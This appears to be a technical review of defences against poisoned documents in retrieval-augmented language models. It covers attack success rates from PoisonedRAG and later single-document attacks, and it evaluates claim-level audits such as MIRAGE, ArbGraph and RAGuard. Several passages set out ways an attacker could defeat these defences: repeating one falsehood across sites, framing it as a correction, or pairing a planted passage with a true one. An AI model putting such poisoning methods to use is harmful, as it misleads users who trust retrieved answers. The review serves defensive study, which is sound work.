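# Claim-level auditing of retrieved evidence against poisoned content

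## Retrieved evidence, poisoned documents and the two questions an audit asks

Claim-level auditing is a defence for language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Anyone who can add a document to the collection these models draw on may be able to change their answers. The defence splits the retrieved documents into individual factual claims, then checks how many independent sources support each claim and how much the answer depends on it. It withholds claims with little support and much influence from the model that writes the final answer. Most of the experiments date from 2026, and many use only fifty or a hundred questions per test.

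### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model on its own has no information about events after its training, and its output sometimes includes made-up facts. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up documents for each question and gives them to the model along with the question. A RAG system needs a collection of documents, a retriever that searches it, and the model. The collection can contain millions of texts. Natural Questions (NQ), a question-answering benchmark used in most research on poisoning, comes with 2,681,468 short texts from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO, another benchmark, has 8,841,823 from the web.

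An encoder turns every document into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on the same subject get similar vectors. The retriever encodes the question too, scores each document by how close its vector is to the question's, and keeps the k documents with the highest scores. Poisoning experiments usually set k to five, sometimes ten. The model then receives the question, the k documents and an instruction on how to use them. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) told the model to answer from the supplied texts and to say that it did not know if the texts did not contain the answer. Such an instruction keeps the model's answers close to the documents even when the documents are false.

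The ranking does not check whether passages are true. It measures closeness of subject, and a false statement of when a bridge opened is just as close to the question "when did the bridge open?" as a true one. Zou and colleagues tested plain false passages, without any wording added to attract the retriever. The retriever put 99% of them in its top five on HotpotQA (a benchmark whose questions take more than one fact to answer), 48% on NQ and 36% on MS-MARCO. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, later stripped the added wording from passages that the PoisonedRAG team had released, and the retriever still returned 93% of them. A different retriever or a longer list of candidates may explain why this figure is so much higher than the 48% on NQ.

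Fluency is also a weak sign of poisoning. Kumar and Sahaym ran the poisoned NQ passages through a perplexity threshold, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and it missed every one. It caught most of the poison they had generated themselves for a medical collection, so detection depends a good deal on who wrote the text.

### What an attacker controls

A poisoned document is one that an attacker has planted or altered so that the system answers a particular question with a false answer the attacker chose. How the attacker does this depends on where the collection comes from. If it comes from Wikipedia, the attacker can edit an article; Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. If it comes from the open web, the attacker can put up a site or a fake news story. If it consists of a company's private files,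 an insider can plant or alter documents.

Researchers differ on what else the attacker may do. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker append one document per question, but not change the existing documents, the retriever, the model or the user's question. Kumar and Sahaym allow more. Their attacker can edit documents as well as insert them, work under several identities, and fill in every self-declared field in a document. The attacker can also use the system as an ordinary customer and learn whether a planted document got through. Even so, honest publishers' documents remain in the collection, and an audit depends on them because it has nothing else to check a suspect claim against.

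A true document can remain in the collection without being among the k retrieved. Zou and colleagues, who describe PoisonedRAG as the first attack of its kind, planted five passages for each of 100 questions per benchmark, in a system that retrieved five documents. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions on NQ, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. But planted passages made up 96% of the retrieved documents on NQ and all of them on HotpotQA, so the model had almost nothing true to read. When the team fixed the number of planted passages among the five at one, the success rate fell to 48%, 54% and 44% respectively. With three, it was between 78% and 84%. Users asking other questions would have noticed very little, because only 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions retrieved a planted passage.

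Later attacks do not need a majority of the retrieved texts. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted one text per question and obtained the false answer 84% to 98% of the time from four OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), also uses one document. Over six models, it averaged 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on NQ. These texts generally present the false answer as newer or better attested than what the other documents contain. Lu and colleagues report 61% to 91% on four small open models, but their test was easy for the attacker. On NQ, the whole collection held 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 planted ones, so a planted text had little competition for retrieval.

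Most of those models are now old. *DenialRAG* (2026) compares five single-document attacks on cheaper and on frontier models, and all five are less effective on the frontier models. The improvement is not steady, since the paper's own attack averaged 52.3% on GPT-4o, 69.3% on GPT-5.2 and 39.7% on GPT-5.5. On these figures, a stronger model helps but does not remove the need to check the evidence.

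### Five documents and one false date

Suppose a user asks what year a bridge opened, and the retriever returns five documents. Document A is a page from a newspaper archive, B is an encyclopaedia article, C is a county engineering record and D is a travel guide. All four give 1931. Document E, which an attacker planted, gives 1947. The bridge is invented, but the ratio of one poisoned document in five matches the test that Zou and colleagues ran.

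A claim is a single factual assertion extracted from a document and stored with a record of its source. Document E may claim that the bridge crosses a river, that it is made of steel and that it opened in 1947, and only the last of these needs to be false. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) stores each claim on a card as an entity, a relation and an object (for the last claim, the bridge, "opened in" and 1947), along with its source document. The card leaves out the persuasive wording around the claim.

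A document's source is whoever is responsible for it. Sources are independent when their errors have no common cause, so that neither copies the other and no one party controls both. If the travel guide (D) took its date from the encyclopaedia (B), the four true documents represent only three independent sources, and a misprint in B would also appear in D. Different names are poor evidence of independence because an attacker can use several identities. Citations inside a document do not add sources either. The planted texts of Lu and colleagues name several authorities that supposedly endorse the false answer, and an auditor who took those names at face value would mistake one author's claim for a consensus.

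A system can use natural language inference (NLI) to work out which claims agree. An NLI classifier judges whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. For example, "the bridge opened in 1931" entails "the bridge existed by 1940", contradicts "the bridge opened in 1947" and is neutral towards "the bridge is made of steel". The classifier compares sentences only with each other, so when documents A and E contradict each other, NLI alone cannot identify the false one.

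Three measures describe how well a defence works. The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the system endorses the attacker's false claim. Researchers count successes differently. Zou and colleagues count one whenever the output contains the attacker's answer as a string. This wrongly includes outputs that mention the answer only to reject it, and misses outputs that spell out a number the attacker wrote in digits. When they checked the method against human readers, string matching gave a success rate of 97% for GPT-4 on NQ, and the readers gave 92%. Yu and colleagues use a language model to judge whether each answer endorses the false claim, rejects it or leaves the matter unclear, which is closer to the definition used here.

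The false-rejection rate, which most papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of clean claims or documents that the defence wrongly rejects. A filter that rejects both E and C stops the attack but also loses one of the four clean documents. A low attack success rate means little without the false-rejection rate, because a filter that rejects everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate for the threshold in use.

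Abstention means declining to answer because too little accepted evidence remains. Models differ widely in how readily they abstain, even with no special defence. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) reports the outcomes of five families of attack on six models. On NQ, open-weight models such as Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 often repeated the planted claim, while gpt-5-mini mostly abstained. Yu and colleagues treat abstention as a security-relevant behaviour rather than a failure, and it is plainly better than confidently giving the false date of 1947. But a system that declines to date the bridge when it has four sound documents withholds an answer it could have given, and some attackers aim only to cause this.

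### Who else says this, and would the answer change without it?

An audit involves two questions about every claim. The first is whether other documents agree with it. Cross-source support is the share of comparable claims from other documents that do. The second is whether the answer would change without the claim. The system removes the claim or its document, generates the answer again and compares the two versions. The size of the difference is the leave-one-out influence.

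Suppose the attack on the bridge question has worked and the model has answered 1947. The audit would then find something like this:

| Document | Year given | Other documents that agree | Answer after removing the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, newspaper archive | 1931 | 3 of 4 | 1947 |
| B, encyclopaedia | 1931 | 3 of 4 | 1947 |
| C, county record | 1931 | 3 of 4 | 1947 |
| D, travel guide | 1931 | 3 of 4 | 1947 |
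| E, planted | 1947 | 0 of 4 | 1931 |

No other document supports Document E, yet the whole answer depends on it. The audit checks for these two conditions together, and Cordon-MAS combines the two measurements into a single risk score. A second planted document with the same date would break this pattern by giving E support.

The second question is needed even though support already singles out E, because a true fact may have only one source, and the bridge example is unusual in having four documents that agree. Zhang and colleagues took 50 NQ questions, retrieved five texts for each with no attack under way, and had GPT-4o-mini judge which texts were truly relevant. Most questions had fewer than three relevant texts, and only a few had four. The NQ tests of Lu and colleagues averaged little more than one clean passage per question. Their HotpotQA tests had exactly two, but where the two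 passages supply different facts, each fact still rests on a single passage. These counts include only passages that the benchmarks label as relevant, so the full collections may well hold more support. Still, a rule that rejected every uncorroborated claim would discard a lot of good evidence, most often on obscure subjects, where users most need to look things up.

Influence alone is also not enough, because a decisive claim may be correct. If documents B, C and D are removed, A is the only unpoisoned page that gives the date. If the model then answers 1931, removing A will change the answer to 1947 or to "I don't know". A has as much influence as any poisoned document, but only because it is the sole source of the correct answer. A correct claim can also have no influence when several documents support it. In the table, removing any one of the four true documents leaves the answer unchanged.

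Influence also varies with the model. According to *One Shot Dominance*, models favour answers that several documents repeat and answers that fit what they learned in training. A planted date may therefore determine one model's answer and have no effect on another's. If the model had answered 1931 in spite of E, removing E would have changed nothing, and an audit by influence alone would have passed the false claim as harmless, which it was for that answer. Cross-source support does not vary with the model, because it depends only on what the retriever returned.

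Together, the two questions clear a lone true claim that the answer does not depend on and a decisive claim that other sources confirm. They do not clear a true claim that is both decisive and unconfirmed. Suppose E were written by a historian who had found the opening ceremony in a 1947 diary and shown that the other four accounts repeat an old mistake. If nobody else had published the correction yet and the model's answer depended on it, E's row in the table would be the same as the planted document's. The wording would not help much either, since several of the recent attacks, as Kumar and Sahaym point out, present their falsehood as a correction.

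## MIRAGE: a graph of claims that support or contradict one another

MIRAGE, a defence that Eletter and colleagues published in July 2026, judges claims only by whether other documents agree with them and ignores how much each claim influences the answer. (An unrelated attack, *MIRAGE* (2025), has the same name.) The defence builds a graph in which every claim is a point and every link joins two claims that support or contradict each other. It never removes a document to see whether the answer changes, so it needs only one call to the language model per question. Eletter and colleagues built it for long-form answers, such as short biographies, which contain many facts.

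### From sentences to links

MIRAGE splits the retrieved passages into sentences and treats each sentence as a claim. This takes less compute than having a language model extract individual facts, but it is coarser. "The steel bridge crosses the river and opened in 1947" would count as one claim even if only the date were false.

The next step compares pairs of claims from different sources. Fifty claims can form about a thousand such pairs, so MIRAGE first filters them by shared words. It keeps a pair only if at least about 62% of the words in one claim also occur in the other. In a check on 30 questions, with half the passages corrupted, the filter cut the average number of pairs from 971 to 38.

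The filter also drops some pairs of claims that agree. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "the bridge opened in 1947" share four of their five words, so they pass. "The river crossing was inaugurated in 1931" contains only three of the five words in "the bridge opened in 1931", or 60%. If every word counts equally, this pair would fail the filter and MIRAGE would miss the agreement. Eletter and colleagues accept this loss because a graph with too few links tends to make the system reject the evidence, which they consider the safer mistake.

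An NLI classifier then estimates how likely it is that one sentence in each remaining pair entails or contradicts the other. These estimates determine whether the pair gets a link of support or of contradiction, and the link's weight. As a check, two annotators labelled 150 pairs by hand, and the classifier matched their merged labels on 90.67%. It recognised 96.5% of the pairs that the annotators called supported but only 71.4% of the unsupported ones. Its mistakes therefore tend to be false findings of support, which are the worse kind for a defence that relies on agreement.

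The retrieved passages may all take one side of a dispute, so MIRAGE also searches for objections. It takes the eight claims with the highest retrieval scores, adds words such as "myth", "controversy" and "correction" to each, and retrieves up to three more passages per claim. A passage counts against the claim if the classifier gives contradiction a probability of at least 0.25 and rates it as more likely than entailment. This threshold is low enough that a passage rated 50% neutral, 30% contradictory and 20% supportive would count. The search may also help attackers who present their falsehood as a correction, because a query containing that word could retrieve more of their texts.

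### The claim score, with numbers

MIRAGE ranks the claims by a score:

s(c) = log(1 + n) + α · trust + β · retrieval score

Here n is the number of claims from other sources that support claim c. The trust value depends on the website, and the retrieval score measures how well the passage matches the question on a scale from 0 to 1. Eletter and colleagues set α to 0.5 and β to 0.3 in all their experiments. Because of the logarithm, each additional supporting claim adds less to the score than the one before. The first adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29.

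MIRAGE takes each source's trust score from a fixed list: 0.90 for Wikipedia, 0.80 for government and university sites, 0.70 for major news outlets, 0.65 for other .org sites, 0.50 for .com sites, 0.40 for passages with no known address and 0.20 for forums. These values are crude (Britannica, a .com site, ranks below every .org site), but they have little effect, because moving from a forum to Wikipedia adds 0.35 to a claim's score, about half as much as a single supporting claim adds.

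The paper works through a small example with the question "Who was Alan Turing?" and six passages, three of them false. Each passage yields one claim:

| Claim | Site | Supporters | Trust | Retrieval score | s(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Turing's dates; wartime cryptanalysis | britannica.com | 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.219 |
| 2. The same dates; work at Bletchley Park | en.wikipedia.org | 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.401 |
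| 3. The Turing machine, 1936 | plato.stanford.edu | 0 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.637 |
| 4. False birth year and wartime post | invented .blog site | 0 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.343 |
| 5. False employer and invention | invented .net site | 0 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.328 |
| 6. False year of death and a prize | invented .org site | 0 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.316 |

Claim 1, for instance, gets 0.693 for its one supporter, 0.250 for trust and 0.276 for retrieval. Claims 1 and 2 support each other because they give the same dates. Each of the three false claims contradicts at least one of them, but contradictions do not affect the score. MIRAGE uses them in the next step, when it greedily prunes the graph to a consistent subset, favouring high scores and not revisiting decisions. In the example it keeps claims 1, 2 and 3.

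The example favors the method. Eletter and colleagues set the invented sites' trust value to 0.20 by hand, for illustration. Under their own list, the .org site would get 0.65, and the score of claim 6 would rise from 0.316 to 0.541. Claim 3 has no supporters and would stay ahead only because it comes from a university site. On a .com site it would have scored 0.487, and the false claim would have outranked it. Pruning might still have removed claim 6 because it contradicts two better-supported claims. Even so, a true claim with a single source has little protection here.

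Pruning also removes fairly few claims. In a sample of 30 questions with every passage corrupted, MIRAGE kept an average of 41 out of 51 claims, which the gate then had to stop.

### The gate

The gate determines whether the language model receives any evidence. It requires that at most 98% of the links among the surviving claims be contradictions and that the claims come from at least two web domains. The Turing example passes easily, with one supporting link, no contradictions and three domains.

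If the gate passes, MIRAGE gives the model the surviving claims with their scores and domains, and instructs it not to add unverified facts. If the gate blocks, MIRAGE discards everything it retrieved and has the model answer from memory. It instructs the model to be open about its uncertainty, avoid speculation and, where unsure, mention what would be needed to verify the answer.

A limit of 98% is very loose, so the rule in effect blocks only evidence in which almost no claims agree. In a graph with 50 links or fewer, one supporting link between two claims is enough to meet the limit, even if all the other links are contradictions.

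With clean passages, the gate passed 87.2% of questions on average over the four datasets. The other 12.8% were false rejections, and each one deprives the user of all the retrieved evidence, not just one document. The gate passed 48.6% of questions when half the passages were false and none when all were. Different gate settings trade false rejections against false acceptances. With the best settings that Eletter and colleagues found for each of three classifiers, the gate passed at least 99.5% of clean questions and at most 0.4% of fully corrupted ones.

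### Four kinds of corruption, and the results

The tests used 766 questions from four long-form datasets: FAVA, LongFact, Biography and AlpacaFact. For each question, the system retrieved 20 passages from cached Google results. A language model then rewrote half or all of the passages to make them false, while keeping them on topic and leaving most of their wording unchanged.

The rewriting followed four patterns in roughly equal numbers. An "unambiguous" corruption changes only one checkable fact, such as the city where a court sits. A "conflicting" one reverses or replaces key facts. A "fabricated" one adds invented details, such as a committee that never existed. A "misleading" one keeps some truths but selects or frames them so that the reader draws a false conclusion. The paper's sample of a misleading corruption also changes a date and the length of a prison sentence, so it does not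 show misleading framing on its own.

None of the rewritten passages was aimed at a particular false answer, so the tests give no attack success rate. Eletter and colleagues measured factuality with VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into claims and checks each one by a separate web search. The score combines the share of claims that the search supports with how many supported claims the answer contains. These are the averages over the four datasets, in percent:

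| Model | No retrieval | Half corrupted, plain RAG | Half corrupted, MIRAGE | All corrupted, plain RAG | All corrupted, MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.88 | 53.88 | 83.43 | 39.87 | 78.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.33 | 54.40 | 80.52 | 37.69 | 73.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.62 | 41.71 | 71.91 | 25.11 | 70.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.73 | 45.12 | 74.87 | 32.67 | 72.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.75 | 46.64 | 74.96 | 30.89 | 71.44 |

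MIRAGE did no harm on clean passages either. GPT-4o-mini scored 87.56% with it and 85.32% without it. All five models tested are small or inexpensive, and frontier models may be better at resisting false passages without help.

### How much of the gain comes from memory

With every passage corrupted, the gate blocked every question, so GPT-4o-mini saw none of the retrieved text. It scored 78.00% answering from memory, compared with 75.88% with no retrieval. MIRAGE gained 38 points over plain RAG in this condition, but switching retrieval off would have gained 36 of them. The other two probably come from the cautious wording of the fallback instruction. Eletter and colleagues say that such differences do not show better use of evidence.

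The result with half the passages corrupted is better evidence for the method. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.43%, 7.6 points above its score from memory, and had documents for nearly half the questions. If it scored about 78% on the questions the gate blocked, as it did under full corruption, it must have averaged about 89% on the others, roughly what MIRAGE achieves on clean passages. This estimate is rough because the blocked questions may be harder or easier than the rest.

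Small differences between conditions mean little. On FAVA, GPT-5-mini with MIRAGE scored 80.97% on clean passages and 86.47% when half of them were corrupted. False passages cannot have improved the evidence, so either the scores are noisy or answering from memory works better on this dataset.

Eletter and colleagues tested ten methods other than MIRAGE with GPT-4o-mini, several of them defences against bad retrieval. On all four datasets, the model scored higher with no retrieval than with any of the ten. MIRAGE also fell below the no-retrieval score when any part was removed. With half the passages corrupted, GPT-4o-mini dropped to 71.04% without the search for counter-evidence, 70.11% without the contradiction rule and 71.31% without the domain rule.

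The datasets help to explain why the model does so well from memory. On LongFact, GPT-4o-mini scored 86.90% from memory and 89.80% with clean retrieved passages, a difference of less than three points. On Biography, it scored 58.99% from memory and 84.53% with clean passages. With half the passages corrupted, MIRAGE reached 70.11% on Biography, about 14 points below the score with clean passages. Losing the passages would matter even more for questions about last week's news or a company's private files. The model has no memory of either, so it would have to abstain or guess if the gate blocked the passages.

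### Whether falsehoods contradict one another

MIRAGE assumes that true accounts agree because they describe the same facts, while false ones are wrong in different ways. This is reasonable when mistakes are independent. If one clerk misreads the date of the bridge as 1937 and another as 1981, the two wrong dates don't support each other.

The test passages fit this idea by construction. The model that rewrote them received one question and one passage at a time, with an instruction to change at least one concrete fact. Its input did not include its changes to the other 19 passages, so two passages could contain the same false date only by coincidence or because the model tended to make similar changes. The corrupted graphs were also sparser. MIRAGE sent 128 pairs per question to the classifier when the passages were clean but only 55 when all were corrupted, as one would expect if every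 rewrite made its passage less similar to the others.

None of the three conditions (clean, half corrupted and fully corrupted) used a falsehood shared between documents. An attacker would normally plant one, as Zou and colleagues did with their five passages per question. If MIRAGE marked five such passages as agreeing, each would have four supporters, worth 1.61 points, while the four true documents in the bridge example have three supporters each, worth 1.39. The planted passages would also supply the support links that the gate needs. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that misinformation repeated across sources may appear trustworthy, and leave coordinated falsehoods to future work. Their results therefore apply to careless or scattered misinformation, and are little guide to how MIRAGE would handle an attacker who repeats the same story on two websites.

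### Domains as a stand-in for independent sources

MIRAGE counts web domains, since it has no record of who wrote a passage or where the author got the information. This rule had the largest effect when all the passages were corrupted. In that setting, removing it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 78.00% to 57.31%, while removing the contradiction rule lowered the score only to 74.18%.

That is odd, because rewriting a passage does not change the website it came from. About 41 claims from 20 passages survived pruning, and they should have covered far more than two domains. The rewritten passages may have lost their URLs. MIRAGE takes the domain from a passage's URL and files passages without one under "unknown", and the rewriting instructions forbade URLs in the new text. If the rewritten passages did not inherit the original URLs, all 20 would count as a single domain and fail the gate regardless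 of their content. The perfect block rate would then be due only to the missing URLs, but passages that an attacker publishes on the web have URLs. Eletter and colleagues have released their code and data, so someone could check this.

Honest publishers also copy from one another, so different domains are not always independent sources. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies and matched 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner and 22 were syndicated. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login notices, but removing that text before matching left the overall share at 18.9%. The true share is probably higher, because the 200,000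 articles were only about 28% of the full collection and the matches for many copies were missing.

Each group of copies covers at least two outlets, so any group could meet MIRAGE's minimum, and 835 groups cover six or more. If an agency report contained an error, every paper that printed the report would count as support for the error. In the bridge example, the travel guide that took its date from the encyclopaedia would also count as a second domain.

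Search assistants already cite copies as if they were separate sources. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao assistant that had passed an automatic correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several web addresses that traced back to the same original evidence. Zhao and colleagues count these origins, which they call evidence roots, instead of addresses. Counting roots comes much closer to measuring the independence an audit needs, but it requires tracing each document back to its root.

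Letting a language model decide would not necessarily help. Metales and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 (the 3B version) 80 false claims about invented people. It accepted 6% of them after a single report and 71% after three identical reports from three outlets, but none when the three reports came from one outlet. The model responded to the number of outlets, much as MIRAGE's gate does. Removing copies beforehand works for light edits. Their text-matching program caught 92% of reprints with the credit line and some of the text cut, but none of the articles that a language model had reworded.

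The domain rule can also reject good evidence. On NQ, whose texts all come from Wikipedia, MIRAGE would find only one domain for every question and so would always answer from memory. A company's internal archive would have the same problem unless the operator replaced web domains with something like departments or authors.

### ArbGraph and credibility in rounds

Another way to deal with copies is to merge matching claims. *ArbGraph* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) uses a language model to split documents into single-fact claims rather than sentences, then combines near-identical claims into one point that lists all the sources. In the bridge example, the four claims of 1931 would become one point and the planted 1947 another, and a link would mark the two as contradictory.

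Merging prevents a repeated claim from looking like many separate confirmations. But the newspaper archive and the county record may have established the date separately, and merging their claims into one point hides that agreement. Support has to come from related claims that are worded differently, such as the claim that the bridge was two years old in 1933.

Each claim has a credibility between 0 and 1, and ArbGraph adjusts it in rounds. It looks for contradictions in which both claims are still above 0.3, and ranks them by an intensity that is highest when both claims are credible and close together:

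I = (p₁ + p₂) / (1 + |p₁ − p₂|)

A language model then judges the top three pairs, using the claims that support each side as context. It picks a winner, or makes no decision if the context is insufficient. The winner's credibility goes up by 0.8 on a log-odds scale and the loser's goes down by the same amount. After the last round, ArbGraph keeps every claim with a credibility of 0.3 or higher.

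Suppose 1931 and 1947 both start at 0.5, which gives the pair an intensity of 1. If 1931 wins the first round, it rises to 0.69 and 1947 falls to 0.31, just enough to stay in the evidence. The intensity is now 0.72, so the pair may come up again, and a second loss would lower 1947 to 0.17 and remove it. One wrong judgement therefore need not decide the outcome. In an ablation on LongFact with Qwen3-4B, replacing the rounds with a single decision lowered the share of reference facts in the answers from 83.3% to 72.2%.

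Every supporter raises a claim's score directly in MIRAGE, whereas support in ArbGraph only informs the model that judges a contradiction, and credibility moves only between the two claims in dispute. ArbGraph also takes more compute, because it calls a language model to extract claims, verify links and judge disputes, while MIRAGE does its comparisons with a small local classifier.

Niu and colleagues tested ArbGraph with two small models and the top five Wikipedia documents per question. On LongFact, the share of reference facts that appeared in the answers rose from 63.5% with plain RAG to 83.3% on Qwen3-4B, and from 64.6% to 84.9% on Llama-3.1-8B. The best competing method reached 79.2% and 81.7%, respectively. On RAGChecker, a benchmark for diagnosing retrieval systems, the share of unsupported or incorrect claims fell from 51.4% to 33.3% on Qwen3-4B. In manual checks, the link classifier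 was right on about 96% of 200 pairs, and the judge of disputes was right in 48 of 50 cases.

These tests contained only ordinary noise, such as a page about the Emergency Alert System among the results for a question about the East Asia Summit, which has the same initials. Niu and colleagues planted no false documents, so the results do not show how ArbGraph would perform under attack. Its rules suggest one weakness, because only a contradiction can lower a claim's credibility. If the retriever returns the planted document but none of the four that give 1931, nothing contradicts the date of 1947, and it keeps its initial credibility.

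## RAGuard: measuring influence by removing one document at a time

A filter can test directly whether an answer depends on a planted date, even when no other document contradicts the date. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) removes each retrieved document in turn, has the model answer again, and rejects the document whose absence changes the answer most. (This is a different team from Kumar and Sahaym, and Cheng and colleagues used the name RAGuard for an unrelated defence in 2025.) The filter never compares documents with one another, so agreement between sources doesn't directly affect its score.

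RAGuard has two layers. The first trains the retriever on pairs of true passages and falsified rewrites, so it learns to rank the rewrites lower. The second is the filter, which Kumar and colleagues call the Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch (ZKIP) because it needs neither examples of poisoned content nor the correct answers.

### The score, with three documents

ZKIP first has the model answer with all k documents to get a reference answer. The model then answers k more times, each time with a different document removed. For each document i, ZKIP calculates two quantities.

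The similarity sᵢ compares the reference answer with the answer given without document i. A small sentence encoder turns both answers into vectors, and sᵢ is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the two answers are identical, so 1 − sᵢ measures the leave-one-out influence of document i.

The entropy change ΔHᵢ is the model's uncertainty with all the documents minus its uncertainty without document i. It is positive if removing the document makes the model more certain. The score combines the two:

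Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + λ[ΔHᵢ]₊

The brackets with the plus sign mean that ZKIP counts a negative change as zero. Kumar and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and remove only the document with the highest score. The model has already answered without that document, so the whole procedure takes k + 1 answers.

Suppose the retriever returns two true documents about the bridge and the planted one. The model answers "The bridge opened in 1947", with an entropy of 0.60. These numbers are invented:

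| Document removed | New answer | s | New entropy | ΔH | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, newspaper archive | The bridge opened in 1947 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B, encyclopaedia | It opened to traffic in 1947 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| E, planted | The bridge opened in 1931 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

ZKIP removes E and the answer becomes 1931. But similarity alone would have picked B, because rewording the sentence moved its vector further than changing the date did. Kumar and colleagues list this as a failure case, since a date that is wrong by one year may barely move the embedding. They also generate answers at a temperature of 0.2, which leaves some randomness in the wording. If the model's confidence had been the same for either date, E would have scored 0.05, and ZKIP would have rejected the encyclopaedia and left the answer at 1947.

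The entropy term is also supposed to separate poison from good evidence. Removing either can change the answer, but Kumar and colleagues argue that the model becomes more certain only when the poison is removed. This is plausible when one false document disagrees with several true ones. But if there is only one of each, removing either ends the disagreement, so removing the true document may make the model more certain of the wrong date.

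How well the term works also depends on how ZKIP estimates entropy. It normalises the probabilities of the tokens (word pieces) in a single answer and calculates their entropy. If normalising means dividing each probability by their sum, the estimate mostly reflects the answer's length. An answer of ten completely certain tokens would get an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten tokens, while a single certain token would get zero. Kumar and colleagues have released their code, so readers can check which calculation they used.

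### What the Natural Questions test measured

The test used 1,000 questions from NQ. A language model rewrote correct passages to contain invented facts, reversed facts or faulty reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini answered from the top five documents. Kumar and colleagues ran ZKIP at two levels of poisoning, once each. The numbers of successful attacks in brackets follow from their rates:

| Retriever | Poisoning | Attackable questions | Attack success without ZKIP | With ZKIP | Recall@5 without ZKIP | With ZKIP |
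|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 10% | 69 | 0.101 (7) | 0.000 | 0.259 | 0.259 |
| Trained against poison | 10% | 69 | 0.072 (5) | 0.000 | 0.319 | 0.314 |
| Clean training | 30% | 190 | 0.053 (10) | 0.000 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Trained against poison | 30% | 190 | 0.068 (13) | 0.000 | 0.318 | 0.274 |

An attackable question is one with a poisoned document among the retrieved candidates. Each condition had between 33 and 190 of them, including the conditions at the 5% and 20% levels, where Kumar and colleagues tested only undefended systems. The fall from 0.101 to zero with ZKIP is therefore a fall from seven successful attacks to none in 69 attempts, and the true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

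The attacks were also weak. Even without a filter, at most one in ten succeeded, whereas PoisonedRAG succeeded on over 90% of questions. The rewritten passages were not optimised for the retriever, and Kumar and colleagues have not yet tested ZKIP on PoisonedRAG's passages.

RAGuard defines a successful attack more narrowly than the rest of this report does. An attack counts only if the poisoned document ranks above the correct one and misleads the model. A false passage ranked second would not count, even if it changed the answer. The paper also doesn't report answer accuracy, so it is unclear how often the model answered correctly once the poison was removed.

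Recall@5 is the share of questions for which the correct document is among the five retrieved. At 30% poisoning, it fell from 0.318 to 0.274 with the retriever trained against poison. Over 1,000 questions, stopping 13 attacks meant losing the correct document for 44 questions. Kumar and colleagues say recall stays within 0.03 of the clean baseline, but that baseline of 0.282 comes from the other retriever, which finds fewer correct documents.

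With the clean-trained retriever, recall did not fall. This is hard to reconcile with a filter that always removes the most influential document, since it should sometimes have removed a correct one. The paper is inconsistent about the rule. In the formula, the top document is removed every time, while a diagram shows removal only above a threshold, and the default settings include no threshold. If ZKIP does remove a document every time, a user with five clean documents always loses one.

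Kumar and colleagues also trained a classifier on eight features of each document, including how the answer and entropy changed when it was removed. It caught 79% of the poisoned documents but also flagged 42% of the clean ones, which gives a rough idea of how many clean documents such signals would reject. These errors occurred even though three of the features used the correct answer, which a working system would not have. In a simpler classifier, retrieval rank mattered most and the entropy change contributed little. Kumar and colleagues have not yet run ZKIP with only one of its two terms, so how much each contributes is unknown.

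ZKIP could also do harm on the 810 or more questions where no poison was retrieved. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tests for side effects by answering each question with and without poison, and with and without the defence. Dahal and Xiong applied this test to TrustRAG, another filter, on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each. They checked the changed answers by hand and confirmed that TrustRAG had prevented 16 false answers and introduced 6 new ones. A similar comparison would show how often ZKIP turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

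### Why influence is not guilt

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a model to make a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports the statement. ZKIP uses only contributive attribution, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it can remove the most informative document, such as the only one with the correct date. Cordon-MAS instead multiplies influence by lack of support.

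An attacker can also make an honest document influential. Dahal and Xiong built attacks in which the false answer appears only when the model combines a planted passage with a true one. Suppose a true document states that the bridge opened two years after the town hall, and a planted one gives a false date for the town hall's opening. Removing either document makes the false answer disappear, so both have full influence. ZKIP might reject the true document and leave the planted one for the next question.

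Some questions produce unstable answers whatever the documents contain. If the model is guessing, removing any document may change its answer, and Kumar and colleagues expect ZKIP to reject documents almost at random. They expect similar trouble with subjective questions, where answers vary for legitimate reasons.

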